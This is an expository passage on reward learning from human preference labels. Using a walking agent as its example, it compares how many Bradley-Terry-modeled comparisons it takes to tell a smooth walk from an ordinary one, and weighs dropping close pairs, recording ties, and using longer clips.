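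If the teacher never errs, both walks always beat the fall. The labels then fit either ranking of the two walks equally well, so no number of them can show which walk has the higher reward. If the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, the fall wins 4.7% of comparisons with the ordinary walk and 2.9% with the smooth one. That difference equals two standard errors after about 900 labels on each pair, or 1,800 in all. Comparing the two walks directly takes about 67 labels to reach the same threshold.

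A difference of 0.5 per 50-step segment adds up to 10 over a 1,000-step episode. The smooth walk earns 70 more than lying on the ground, so missing that difference loses a seventh of the possible gain. The problem also grows during training, because once the agent is competent, most pairs consist of good attempts.

Dropping a pair is better than training on a label that is usually wrong, as with the simulated teachers who flip every close comparison. But when a person is right 62% of the time, dropping those labels loses the only efficient evidence about which walk is better. If the person would rather call a tie, recording the tie at least keeps the two predicted returns close together.

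Longer clips are another option. If the clips are four times as long, the margin between the walks grows to 2 and the teacher picks the better one 88% of the time. About 7 labels are then enough, instead of 67, and the total viewing time falls by more than half. But each label then covers 200 steps instead of 50, so it is harder to tell which steps made the difference.
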